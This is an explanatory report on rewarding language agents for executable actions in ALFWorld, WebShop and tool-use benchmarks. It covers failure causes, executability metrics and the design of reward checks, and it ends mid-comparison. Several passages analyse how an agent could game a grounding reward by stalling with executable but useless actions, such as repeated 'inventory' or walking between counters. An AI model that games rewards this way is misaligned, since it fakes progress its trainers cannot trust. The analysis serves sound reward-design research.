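# Action grounding rewards for language agents: rewarding executable actions alongside task progress

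## Language agents, executable actions and rewards

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, reading an observation and writing an action at each one. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more probable. In this training, the agent receives an action grounding reward whenever the environment can carry out its action. An agent could keep earning this reward without finishing the task, so trainers combine it with a reward for completing the task or making progress on it.

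### One task, step by step

Much of the research uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020, *ALFWorld*) built by turning the household tasks of an older visual benchmark into text games. One task is "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine". *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the logs of two agents attempting this task in a room that was not in their training. Both agents started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and had the same 100 steps of training, except that one also received a small penalty for every game step whose observation repeated an earlier one.

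At each step, the prompt contains the task, the recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of the actions the environment currently accepts. The model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and a single action between another. A program extracts the action and passes only that to ALFWorld, which returns a new observation. *State-OPD* (2026), a study of how small agents learn from larger ones, describes this loop formally, with each response affecting the environment only through the extracted action.

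In both runs, the agent starts with "go to sinkbasin 1" and finds the basin empty. The published log omits its reasoning, which was probably that it should look for a mug on another surface. It then finds a mug with "go to countertop 1" and picks it up with "take mug 1 from countertop 1". In one run, the agent goes to the fridge, cools the mug, and puts it in the coffee machine, taking eight steps in all. In the other, the agent returns to the sink basin and repeatedly issues a command for the location it is already at. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for 31 of that run's 50 steps, and the agent reaches the step limit without cooling the mug.

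Shridhar and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020. The reply to a failed action contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most probable action tends to repeat the same wrong one. Their agent dealt with this only at test time, by trying up to five alternative wordings after a failure until one succeeded. A grounding reward addresses the same problem during training.

### Four properties of an action

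Calling an action "valid" can mean several things, and the mug task is enough to pull them apart.

| Output, and the agent's situation | Well-formed | Executable | Changes or reveals something | Advances the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the fridge, with no action between the tags | no | no | no | no |
| "cool mug 1 with fridge 1", while at the countertop | yes | no | no | no |
| "inventory", just after picking up the mug | yes | yes | no | no |
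| "go to sinkbasin 1", with the mug in hand | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "cool mug 1 with fridge 1", at the fridge with the mug in hand | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An action is well-formed if a program can parse it out of the model's text. It is executable if all its preconditions hold in the current state. ALFWorld stores that state as a set of facts in PDDL, a language for planning problems. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player is at a microwave, a mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed but can be opened. "Open microwave" is therefore executable, and it replaces the fact "closed" with "open". Because the facts are explicit, the environment can compute the full list of executable actions at any moment. Many papers call these actions "admissible".

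Many admissible actions bring the agent no closer to its goal. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the admissible actions for a related task, putting a cool mug in a cabinet. They include "inventory" and "look", which change nothing, and "take winebottle 1 from cabinet 1", which would change the kitchen but not help with the mug. In this report, stalling means issuing executable actions that do not advance the task, as the second agent does when it walks back to the basin.

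A program can check the first two properties. Whether an action has the fourth is partly a matter of judgement. For example, opening an empty drawer moves nothing towards the coffee machine, but it rules out one place where a mug might have been. Even the check on executability can go wrong if it relies on the wrong evidence. According to Shridhar and colleagues, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" both for failed actions and for actions that don't change the state, so the reply alone doesn't show whether an action lacked the second property or only the third.

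Papers also use "executable" differently. In *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) call an action "grounded (executable)" if it belongs to the agent's action space, and add that such an action may still fail if its conditions aren't met. Their use of "executable" is therefore close to "well-formed".

### ALFWorld and WebShop

ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks of six types: placing an object somewhere, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it. One test set has 140 tasks in rooms that also occur in training, and another has 134 in new rooms. The agent must go to a drawer or counter to see what is there, and must open closed containers to see inside, so it spends much of any run searching. The environment gives its reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

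The other common test bed is a mock online shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written instructions for what to buy. There are two kinds of action, typing a search and clicking a button. Searching is possible only on the search page, and on every other page the agent can only click. Buying a product ends the episode and brings a reward between 0 and 1:

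reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes asked for + options asked for + 1)

One instruction specifies black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. That makes two attributes (good in rain and soft soles), one option (colour) and a price limit. A waterproof pair in the right colours at the right price but with hard soles would earn a reward of 3/4.

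The two environments treat a failed action differently, which matters for rewarding executability. WebShop has no failure message, as Dupty and colleagues point out. It ignores a click on a button that is not on the page and returns the same page. Episodes also differ in length. In the *SPA-RL* datasets (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025), tasks average 3.6 turns in WebShop, 8.0 in ALFWorld and 11.5 in VirtualHome, a second simulated household.

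### Why a reward at the end teaches early steps little

In reinforcement learning the agent's policy is its probability of choosing each action, given what it has seen so far. A rollout is one complete episode generated with that policy. The return at step t adds up the rewards from that step onwards, counting later ones for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 0.95 for the step-level methods it compares on ALFWorld and WebShop. At that value, with a single reward of 1 at the end, the first action has a return of about 0.70 in the eight-step mug run and about 0.08 in a run that succeeds at step 50.

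Training uses the advantage, which is how much better an action or rollout did than a baseline, rather than the raw return. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with a larger advantage in either direction causing a stronger change. The two algorithms that recur in this field get their baselines in different ways. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the value network, to estimate the return the agent can expect from each situation. It also limits how far a single update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) runs the same task several times and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value network.

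Both struggle when the only reward comes at the end. For PPO, Wang and colleagues work through the arithmetic. PPO usually builds its advantage from one-step surprises,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the value network's estimate for a situation s. The advantage at step t is the sum of the surprises from t onwards, and a surprise k steps later counts with weight (γλ)^k, where λ is a second constant between 0 and 1. If every reward before the end is zero and the estimates change from step to step only through the discount, all the surprises vanish except the last. An action at step t of an n-step run then receives that last surprise multiplied by (γλ)^(n−1−t). With γ and λ both at 0.95, the first action of a 50-step run gets less than one hundredth of it.

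That result rests on the strong assumption that PPO's value network has not yet learned which situations are promising. This is realistic early in training, when there are few successes to learn from. A network that had learned to distinguish runs with the mug in hand from runs without it would raise its estimate at the pick-up, so the pick-up would get credit immediately.

GRPO has the opposite problem, because the signal reaches the early steps at full strength but is the same for every step. Suppose that two of eight rollouts of the mug task succeed. The average reward is 0.25, and after division by the standard deviation each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every action in a failed rollout receives the −0.6, including the sensible ones that found the mug and picked it up, and every detour in a successful rollout receives the 1.7. If all eight fail,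 all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes giving every step in a rollout the same advantage as a collapse of "step-level distinctions". Its method restores some of them by comparing actions that different rollouts took from the same situation.

This difficulty is generally called credit assignment. Another way to address it is to keep the algorithm unchanged and provide a reward at every step.

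### The mixed reward

Researchers were training language models through interaction to achieve "grounding" before the reward of that name existed. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a 780-million-parameter language model in a grid world with six text commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". They aimed for what they called functional grounding, meaning that the model's internal processing of words should match how the environment behaves closely enough for the model to predict and control it. The method computed the model's probability for each possible command and sampled one, instead of letting the model write freely, so malformed commands could not occur. They hoped training would produce grounding, but they rewarded the model only for reaching the goal, and no part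 of the reward measured grounding.

In *SPA-RL*, from May 2025, Wang and colleagues gave it a term of its own. Their reward for step t is

r_t = αc_t + βg_t

Here c_t is the progress reward, an estimate of how much the action advanced the task, and g_t is the grounding reward, which is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 otherwise. The constants α and β are positive, and their ratio β/α, the balancing weight, sets how much an executable action counts relative to progress. The average of g_t over a rollout is the executability rate, which Wang and colleagues report as "grounding accuracy".

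They added the grounding term g_t because c_t does not guarantee that an action will work. Their progress estimator, a separately trained model, takes the history and the proposed action as input, but not the environment's response. It could count "cool mug 1 with fridge 1" as progress even when the agent is standing at the countertop, because the task requires cooling the mug. In that case, the agent gets no reward from g_t.

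In the mug task, the agent receives no β for the output without an action or for trying to cool the mug at a distance. It receives β for "inventory", for walking back to the basin and for cooling the mug at the fridge, and only c_t can distinguish these three. The formula doesn't directly reward changing or revealing something, so an agent that checks its inventory ten times receives β ten times unless the progress term penalizes it.

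Earlier work on tool use also combined these two rewards. *StepTool* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models that call external programs. It rewarded each intermediate call with α times its success plus its contribution to the final answer, and rewarded the last step separately for solving the user's request. Yu, Wang and colleagues included the contribution term because "simply making a correct tool call does not guarantee progress". *SPA-RL* instead replaces the final reward with progress estimates, which are trained to add up over a rollout to roughly what the final reward would have been. Leaving discounting aside, a whole rollout in *SPA-RL* therefore earns about α times the final reward plus β times the number of executable actions in it.

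A simpler and widespread arrangement penalizes invalid actions instead of rewarding valid ones. In the experiments of *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, the agent gets 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing it, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action. This penalty uses the same information as g_t but creates a different incentive, because an extra valid action that makes no progress on the task earns nothing under the penalty but earns β under the mixed reward.

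## Why agents that reason well issue actions that cannot be executed

How much a grounding reward can help depends on why actions fail. Sometimes the model writes a command that the current state does not allow, and training may reduce these failures. Other failures come from the interface between the model and the environment, and a developer can eliminate them without any training.

### Five causes of failure

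The simplest cause is output that a program cannot parse. If the agent in the mug task writes "I'll cool the mug now" between the action tags, its reasoning may be sound, but ALFWorld has no such command.

A correctly formed command can also fail because it uses a name the environment does not recognize. In ALFWorld, "cool mug 1 with refrigerator 1" fails because the appliance is called "fridge 1". Names are harder to guess when they carry no meaning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models planning tasks whose rules were in a hidden PDDL model. It replaced object names such as "airplane_1" with random strings such as "air_4f77ec" to make the models less likely to recall published plans, so an agent had to copy every identifier exactly.

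A command with an unmet precondition still looks valid on its own. In one domain, the agent assigns traffic to servers, and a server can take more traffic only while its load is below its capacity. If the agent assigns traffic to a full server, the action fails even though the action and the server name are both real.

Sometimes an action's precondition held earlier, and the agent is relying on stale information. In a hospital, for example, discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty. An agent that discharges a patient but still remembers the bed as clean will try to put the next patient in it.

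The last cause is a missing result from an earlier step. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete a contact with a tool that needs the contact's stored identifier. The agent passes the contact's phone number instead. Both are strings, so the call passes a type check, but no contact has that identifier and the environment rejects the call. A search by phone number would have returned the correct identifier.

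The mix of causes varies with the model and the interface. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked four models for complete plans, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that could not be executed, depending on the prompting strategy. Only 1.3% of the outputs were malformed, counting those that used unknown names. With other models and prompts, described below, most failures occur at parsing.

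### Why reasoning does not prevent these failures

The model does not observe the environment's state directly and has to infer it from past observations. Each action changes part of that state, and if the model misses a change, the error carries over into every later step. Sound reasoning from a false premise can then produce an action that fails. Plans written in advance are more prone to this, because the tenth step depends on nine predicted changes, all unchecked against the real state.

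Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the models act one step at a time. The agent could ask for the current state at any time, and the instructions advised it to do so when unsure. An action with an unmet precondition ended the episode, as it might in a system where such an action does damage. This happened in 66% to 68% of the episodes on solvable tasks. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the episodes in which they acted.

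More checking would probably have helped, but a lack of checking cannot fully explain the failures. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a full plan in advance, without being able to check anything, but only 40% when it acted step by step. An agent acting step by step could have fetched the task description, written the same plan and carried it out, so the environment did not cause the drop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues favour overconfident commitment as the explanation, meaning that the agents chose single actions before they had a complete plan and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely verified.

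Adding a critic did not help either. A second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action before the environment received it, but violations still ended 66% of the episodes, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it had no independent information to correct a wrong belief.

When the models were asked to reason step by step before planning, the share of executable plans rose from 62.5% to 80% for GPT-4o but fell from 45% to 27.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These figures are rough because each condition had only 40 solvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also deliberately chose older models without built-in long reasoning.

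*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that false beliefs persist because they stay in the text. Li and colleagues tested agents in a simulated kitchen and randomly added items to the observations or removed them. One agent used ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and single actions, with the whole history in its prompt. Its success rate fell from 74% to 62% when the noise came every five steps. Their own agent relied on a program that kept a graph of the scene and corrected it with each new observation, and its success rate stayed at 93%. They attribute the difference to false observations remaining in the ReAct prompt beside the true ones, whereas a later update removes them from the graph.

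Predicting the effect of a given action is evidently a different skill from writing an action that works. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict the observation that follows an action in ALFWorld. They trained another copy in the same way but with wrong targets, which were real observations taken from unrelated steps. The first copy predicted correctly 57% of the time and the second 27%. But when both had to write their own commands without a list to choose from, 65% of the first copy's steps failed, compared with 50% of the second's.

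One of their logs shows the reverse mismatch, where the reasoning is wrong but the action can be executed. An agent holding an apple at an open microwave reasons that heating the apple there will not work because there is no apple inside. It considers the stove, then issues "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" anyway. The command succeeds because ALFWorld only requires the agent to be holding the apple.

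### Measuring how long a run stays executable

A success rate gives little information about these failures, because an agent can have an action rejected, fix the mistake and still finish the task. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore measured how far each run gets before its first failure. Their agents call software tools, and a call counts as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its specification, all explicit preconditions hold, and every value the call refers to exists and has the right type.

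A prefix is the first k calls of a run. It is executable if each call works in the state produced by the earlier ones. A program that uses no language model replays the calls in order and stops at the first rejection. An agent gets full credit for any sequence of calls that works, because the program does not compare the calls with a reference solution.

Four measures follow from this, for a run of T calls:

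- First-error depth is the position of the first rejected call, or T + 1 if there is none.
- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with no rejected call.
- The area under the curve is the average over runs of (first-error depth − 1) / T, which is the fraction of a run that comes before the first error. The curve in question plots the share of runs still free of errors at each depth.
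- The recovery rate is the share of runs that complete the task among those with a rejected call.

The contact example makes a small worked case when set beside an error-free run and an invented one that fails.

| Run | Calls | First-error depth | Fraction before first error | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete with the phone number (rejected), search, delete | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Search, delete | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
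| Four calls, only the third rejected | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | no |

One of the three runs is fully executable, so the trajectory executability rate is 0.33. The area under the curve is (0 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. One of the two runs with a rejected call completed its task, so the recovery rate is 0.5. These measures are stricter than the executability rate from the previous section, which is the average of g_t. In the top row, two of the three calls worked, so the executability rate is 0.67, but the area measure is zero because the error came first.

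Final success splits exactly into two parts:

final success = TER × (success rate of fully executable runs) + (1 − TER) × (recovery rate)

where TER is the trajectory executability rate. In the example this is 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.67. An agent can therefore reach a high success rate by avoiding errors or by recovering from them, and the success rate alone does not distinguish the two.

### High success with invalid calls

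Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to three benchmarks. They took 200 tasks from the multi-turn part of BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and 200 from ToolSandbox, where tools change a persistent state and a simulated user takes part. They also used all 164 airline and retail customer-service tasks in the standard set of τ³-bench. Three models (GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick) attempted every task with each of four agent designs, for a total of 6,768 rollouts.

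The simplest design was ReAct. In the second, the model first wrote a plan but did not have to follow it. In the third, the plan steered execution, and nobody had checked it. The fourth was the same except that a verifier examined the plan before the first call. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on BFCL:

| Agent | Trajectory executability rate | Area under the curve | Recovery rate | Final success |
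|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Plan written but optional | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Plan steers execution, unchecked | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Plan steers execution, checked first | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

With an unchecked plan, the agent completed 94% of its tasks, far more than ReAct, but only 47% of its runs were fully executable. About half of its successes came after at least one rejected call. The first step was invalid in 23% of its runs, compared with 5% for ReAct. In the extreme case, Llama-4 Maverick with an unchecked plan succeeded in 148 of 200 runs, and 138 of those contained a rejected call.

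An outcome reward would score the agents in the last two rows equally, since both finish 94% of their tasks. A grounding reward would score them differently because it counts each rejected call. Whether this distinction is worth making depends on the application. A rejected lookup in a simulator wastes one step, but an invalid call in the middle of a payment can leave a problem that a person has to fix.

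### What checking the plan changed

The verifier in the fourth design is a language model, separate from the program that scores the runs. It checks that every planned tool exists, that the arguments fit, that each value comes from the prompt, the initial state or an earlier step, and that the preconditions will hold when they are needed. If it finds a fault, it reports the earliest faulty step and the planner tries again, up to a total of five plans. None of this involves calls to the environment, so a rejected plan does not count as a failed call.

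On BFCL, checking doubled GPT-5.4's trajectory executability rate from 0.47 to 0.94 but did not change its final success. Executability rose more for the weaker models, by 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and by 0.83 for Llama-4 Maverick. On ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4's executability rose about as much as on BFCL, from 0.48 to 0.94. Its final success fell from 0.69 to 0.63, but this difference is well within the uncertainty of a 200-task sample.

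On the customer-service tasks, by contrast, checking plans did not make more runs fully executable. With GPT-5.4, 95% of ReAct runs were already fully executable, and the agents with unchecked and checked plans both reached 93%. With Llama-4 Maverick, the rate was 51% with checking and 60% without. In a follow-up on the same 164 tasks, Rezaeian and colleagues started every condition from the same initial plan and varied the verifier. No version measurably changed executability. Using GPT-5.4 as the verifier and allowing five plans raised the rate by 0.6 percentage points and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.

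They suggest that in these conversations the user's replies and the changing records make any advance plan out of date, however carefully a verifier has checked it. This is consistent with the account of drifting state above, but they did not test it. The gain on the other two benchmarks cannot be attributed to the checking alone, because the verifier and the revised plans also added computation.

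### Correct reasoning followed by a poor choice

Researchers often describe agents that reason well and act badly as having a "knowing-doing gap". Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured one in a bandit task. The agent faces a row of coloured buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own unknown average, and has 50 presses in which to collect as much as possible. A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives every button a score:

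score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current step number and n is how many times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for those with none, so the method tries every button at least once.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model, to write out the UCB method, compute the scores and then act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest really had the highest score, which happened in 87% of cases. Even then, the model chose that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper elsewhere says 64%).

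In a published example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It computed scores of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green and wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores because they were untried, but then pressed green.

The agent could press any button at any time, so all these choices were executable. The grounding reward g_t would have been 1 at each step, and training on it would not have discouraged the model from pressing green. The knowing-doing gap is therefore distinct from the executability problem, although in both the written reasoning fails to determine the action that follows. An agent that notes that the mug must be at the fridge and then tries to cool it from the countertop shows both problems, but the grounding reward reflects only the executability failure.

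In the bandit problem, the agent needed a reward for its choice of button. When Schmied and colleagues added a bonus of 1 the first time the agent tried each button in an episode, the share of buttons it tried rose from 50% to 70%.

### Action lists and action templates

In the mug runs of the previous section, the prompt listed every action ALFWorld would accept at that moment. Many environments supply only templates that the agent must fill in, such as "cool (object) with (receptacle)". *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng et al., 2025) compared full action lists with templates across 16 models.

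In ALFWorld, where the list of valid actions has 30 to 40 entries, every model did better with the list than with templates, by 33 percentage points on average. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 87% of the tasks with the list and 27% with templates. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, accepts 400 to 600 actions at a time, which reduce to 26 templates. There, 13 of the 16 models scored higher with the templates, by 8 points on average.

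Agents seem to issue actions that cannot be executed partly because the list of commands they are given is too long. Xu and colleagues padded ALFWorld's list to 1,024 entries with plausible commands that either would not work or were irrelevant to the task, and success fell steadily as the list grew. A list helps most when it is short and contains only executable commands.

Long reasoning did not make up for the missing list. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, completed 65% of the ALFWorld tasks with a list and 14% with templates. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, completed 50% and 7%. The best results with templates came from LongCat (41%) and Kimi-K2 (35%). Xu and colleagues attribute these results to the two models' heavy training on multi-turn tool use, which requires filling in parameters repeatedly. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of finished models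 that differ in many other ways.

Listing the executable actions in the prompt also does not force the model to choose one of them. In the ALFWorld experiments of Che and colleagues, 63% of the untrained Qwen model's steps failed with the list and 98% failed without it. Its success rate was 11% with the list and almost zero without it. Xu and colleagues got much higher success rates from a model of the same family and size, 49% with lists and 27% with templates. They showed it the complete history of the episode, whereas Che and colleagues showed only the most recent steps, and the prompts also differed in other ways. The benefit of a list is therefore hard to state as a single number.

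Even after training, agents still need to be told which actions are legal. Schmied and colleagues trained a small model to play tic-tac-toe, where a move to an occupied square is illegal. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the model averaged 0.75 per game when the prompt listed the legal moves and 0.45 when it did not.

Even a strong model can fail because of the interface. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 134 ALFWorld tasks but could report no ReAct score for either, because both models kept writing action strings that ALFWorld did not recognise and the runs ended in loops of invalid actions. In three other agent frameworks, the same models completed between 75% and 97% of the tasks, so they could solve household problems. Those frameworks also handle memory and planning differently from ReAct, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output format.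 Still, the missing scores do not measure how well the models reason.

### What training can fix and what the interface can fix

Unparseable output and unknown names are mainly interface problems. An agent that chooses from a fixed set of commands, as in the grid world of Carta and colleagues, can produce neither. If the agent has to write its commands, a developer can restrict its output to known tools and argument types. Rezaeian and colleagues point out that such restrictions can prevent malformed arguments but do not ensure that the object exists or that the preconditions hold.

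Training can also reduce unparseable output. Schmied and colleagues subtracted 5 from the reward whenever a program could not find a valid action in the model's text, and their models learned to produce valid actions early in training.

The best remedy for unmet preconditions depends on what the environment can compute. ALFWorld can list its executable actions. A program with access to the rules can test each command before running it, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend this check in place of a critic that only rereads the history. The check would turn a fatal violation into an error message, though they say it is an open question whether agents would then recover. Web pages and desktop programs seldom come with such explicit rules, so the agent has to learn the preconditions from experience. A grounding reward is most useful in these environments.

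A program that maintains the current state, like the scene graph of Li and colleagues, only partly solves the problems of stale information and missing results. The agent still has to look up a contact's identifier before deleting the contact, for example, and it can learn to do so when its premature calls are rejected.

Che and colleagues never rewarded their agents for executable actions, yet failures fell during training. Without an action list, failed steps dropped from 98% to 65% after training on correct predictions. They dropped to 56% when a coin flip decided each reward, making it independent of the environment and the model's answer. Che and colleagues observed that the trained agents compared more alternatives before acting and spent far fewer steps repeating themselves. A fall in invalid actions after training with a grounding reward is therefore weak evidence for the reward unless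 a run without it serves as a comparison.

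## Turning executability into a reward signal

Computing g_t requires a program that decides whether the environment could carry out each output. The program can use the model's text, a list of legal actions, the environment's reply, or the change in the environment's state. These sometimes lead to different decisions about the same output, so two teams that both "reward valid actions" may be rewarding different behaviour.

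### From an output to a 1 or a 0

In ALFWorld, which can list its executable actions, the check takes five steps:

1. Save the list of executable actions before the agent acts.
2. Extract the text between the action tags. If there is none, record 0 and stop.
3. Clean up the text and look for it in the saved list.
4. Run the action and read the reply.
5. Record 1 if the action was on the list and 0 if it was not. Log any disagreement between the list and the reply, such as a listed action that returns "Nothing happens."

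The program has to read the list of executable actions before the agent acts, because the action can change the list. "Open cabinet 1" is executable while the cabinet is closed and drops off the list once it is open. If the program read the list after the action, it would give a reward of 0 to every successful opening.

For the third step, a trainer can borrow a rule from *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a training method that pools experience from different tasks. *BLPO* treats two commands as the same action if they differ only in capital letters, spacing or character encoding. It preserves object names and numbers, since "apple 1" and "apple 2" are different objects. If a check uses this rule, the environment should receive the cleaned text too. Otherwise the program might record 1 for a command that the environment rejects because of a capital letter.

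A check gives a false positive when it records 1 for an action that the environment could not carry out, so the agent earns β for a failure. It gives a false negative when it records 0 for an action that worked, and training then discourages that action.

### Errors in different environments

| Evidence | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | "cool mug 1 with fridge 1" at the countertop | a good command outside the tags |
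| ALFWorld's failure message | none, if every failure returns it | an action that worked but changed nothing |
| List of legal actions | a Sokoban move into a wall | a command missing from a shortened list |
| State before and after | a web page that refreshed by itself | "inventory" |
| A tool's error code | a failure that the tool returns as ordinary text | a good call that timed out |

In ALFWorld, the list is better evidence than the message, because the message can also follow an action that worked. The list also settles the case of an agent that appears to stall by "going to" the place where it already is. *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Yan, Ou and colleagues, 2025) prints the list for an agent that has just opened drawer 2. Of its 27 entries, 23 are "go to" commands, but none is "go to drawer 2". The mug agent that kept issuing a command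 for its own location would therefore get g_t = 0 each time, so a grounding reward would discourage that loop. If the agent instead walked back and forth between two counters, it would get g_t = 1 at every step.

Editing the list can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues leave "help" out of the list they show the agent, presumably because it does nothing for the task. A check that used the shortened list would record 0 for "help", even though ALFWorld accepts it.

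WebShop returns no error when it ignores a click, but invalid clicks can be detected from the page itself. Chen and colleagues list the available actions using the page's search box and clickable elements, and a program can check each click against that list before running it. Searches need a looser test, because any text is a valid query as long as the page has a search box.

Comparing the page before and after the click is less reliable, because a successful click may return the same page, as an ignored click always does. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a WebShop state by both the page and the options the agent has selected, to tell product configurations apart. If the page text does not show those selections, comparing only the text would record a successful choice of size as a failure.

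In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, comparing the board before and after a move is a better test of executability than checking the move against the list of admissible actions. Feng and colleagues' prompt always lists the same four actions (up, down, left and right), even when one of them would run into a wall and leave the board unchanged.

When a call fails, software tools usually return an error. A schema error means the arguments do not fit the tool's specification, while a precondition error means they fit but the current state does not allow the call. A check based only on the schema would record 1 for the earlier attempt to delete a contact by its phone number.

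Some errors are not caused by the agent's choice. If a server times out, the program should leave that step out of the reward or, if it is safe, repeat the call. A search that runs correctly and finds nothing should get 1, because g_t measures whether the call worked, and the progress reward can measure whether it helped. A developer has to make these decisions for each tool, so the check takes more work to build than in ALFWorld.

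### What published penalties count as invalid

Chen and colleagues use the same reward of 10 for success and the same penalty of 0.1 as *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, but they apply the penalty only if the output breaks the required format or the parser finds no action in it. An agent that stands at the countertop and tries to cool the mug is therefore not penalized.

They give such a command its own label, "well formed but inadmissible". Their method compares the returns of different actions taken after the same observation, and the label keeps rejected commands separate from accepted ones.

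The rejected command still indirectly lowers the return when the run succeeds. With their discount factor of 0.95, an action five steps before success has a return of 10 × 0.95⁵, or about 7.74. If the environment rejects a command in the same situation, the agent needs one extra step, and the rejected command has a return of about 7.35. The difference of 0.39 is larger than the format penalty. But most early runs fail, and in a failed run the return from the task is zero anyway, so the rejected command doesn't lower it.

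Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR-Turbo*, penalize inadmissible commands directly. They trained agents that receive images of the ALFWorld rooms, with this reward at each step:

r = 50 × [task completed] + [subgoal reached] − [action outside the admissible set]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes the well-formed actions for which g_t would be 0, and the subgoal term is a simple progress reward.

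Feng and colleagues use validity to filter actions, but do not reward or penalize it. For each task, they build a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are the actions that led from one state to another. An action enters the graph only if it passes a test based on the action and the states before and after it. It earns a reward if it shortens the path to a state in which some rollout succeeded.

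The filter is necessary because "Nothing happens." is the same text wherever a command fails. Suppose the agent issues a failed command at the countertop in one rollout, and in another it issues one at the fridge and then cools the mug. Without the filter, both failures would lead to the same "Nothing happens." node, and the graph would contain a route from the countertop to a cooled mug that skips the walk to the fridge. In WebShop and Sokoban, an invalid action can instead appear as an edge from a state to itself. The action's reward is zero because the distance to success has not changed.

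| Method | No readable action | "cool mug 1 with fridge 1" at the countertop |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | loses 0.1 | no direct loss |
| Wei and colleagues | depends on the parser | loses 1 |
| Feng and colleagues | stays out of the graph | stays out of the graph |

Under a format penalty, an agent could learn to avoid malformed output, bringing its "invalid actions" close to zero, while the environment kept rejecting its commands. Reported invalid action rates can also leave out rejected commands. Dupty and colleagues report rates of 4.08% and 2.79% for two methods in ALFWorld, where they count both malformed output and failed commands. For the same methods in WebShop, they report 0.14% and 0.09% but count only malformed output, so those figures do not show whether the agents' clicks worked.

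### A bonus and a penalty create different incentives

The mixed reward of Wang and colleagues pays a bonus for each executable action, while Wei and colleagues subtract a penalty for each inadmissible one. Suppose that a rollout has T steps and V of them are executable. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

bonus = βV

penalty = −β(T − V) = βV − βT

The two versions differ by βT. If every rollout has the same length, this is a constant, so both versions rank the rollouts in the same order. GRPO also produces identical advantages, because it subtracts the group's average reward. If the lengths vary, the two versions can rank the rollouts differently. The two mug runs from the first section make a good test, with each "Nothing happens." counted as a failed action. The third run is invented.

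| Rollout | T | V | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cools the mug and delivers it | 8 | 8 | 8β | 0 |
| Repeats a failing command up to the step limit | 50 | 19 | 19β | −31β |
| Quits after one executable action | 1 | 1 | β | 0 |

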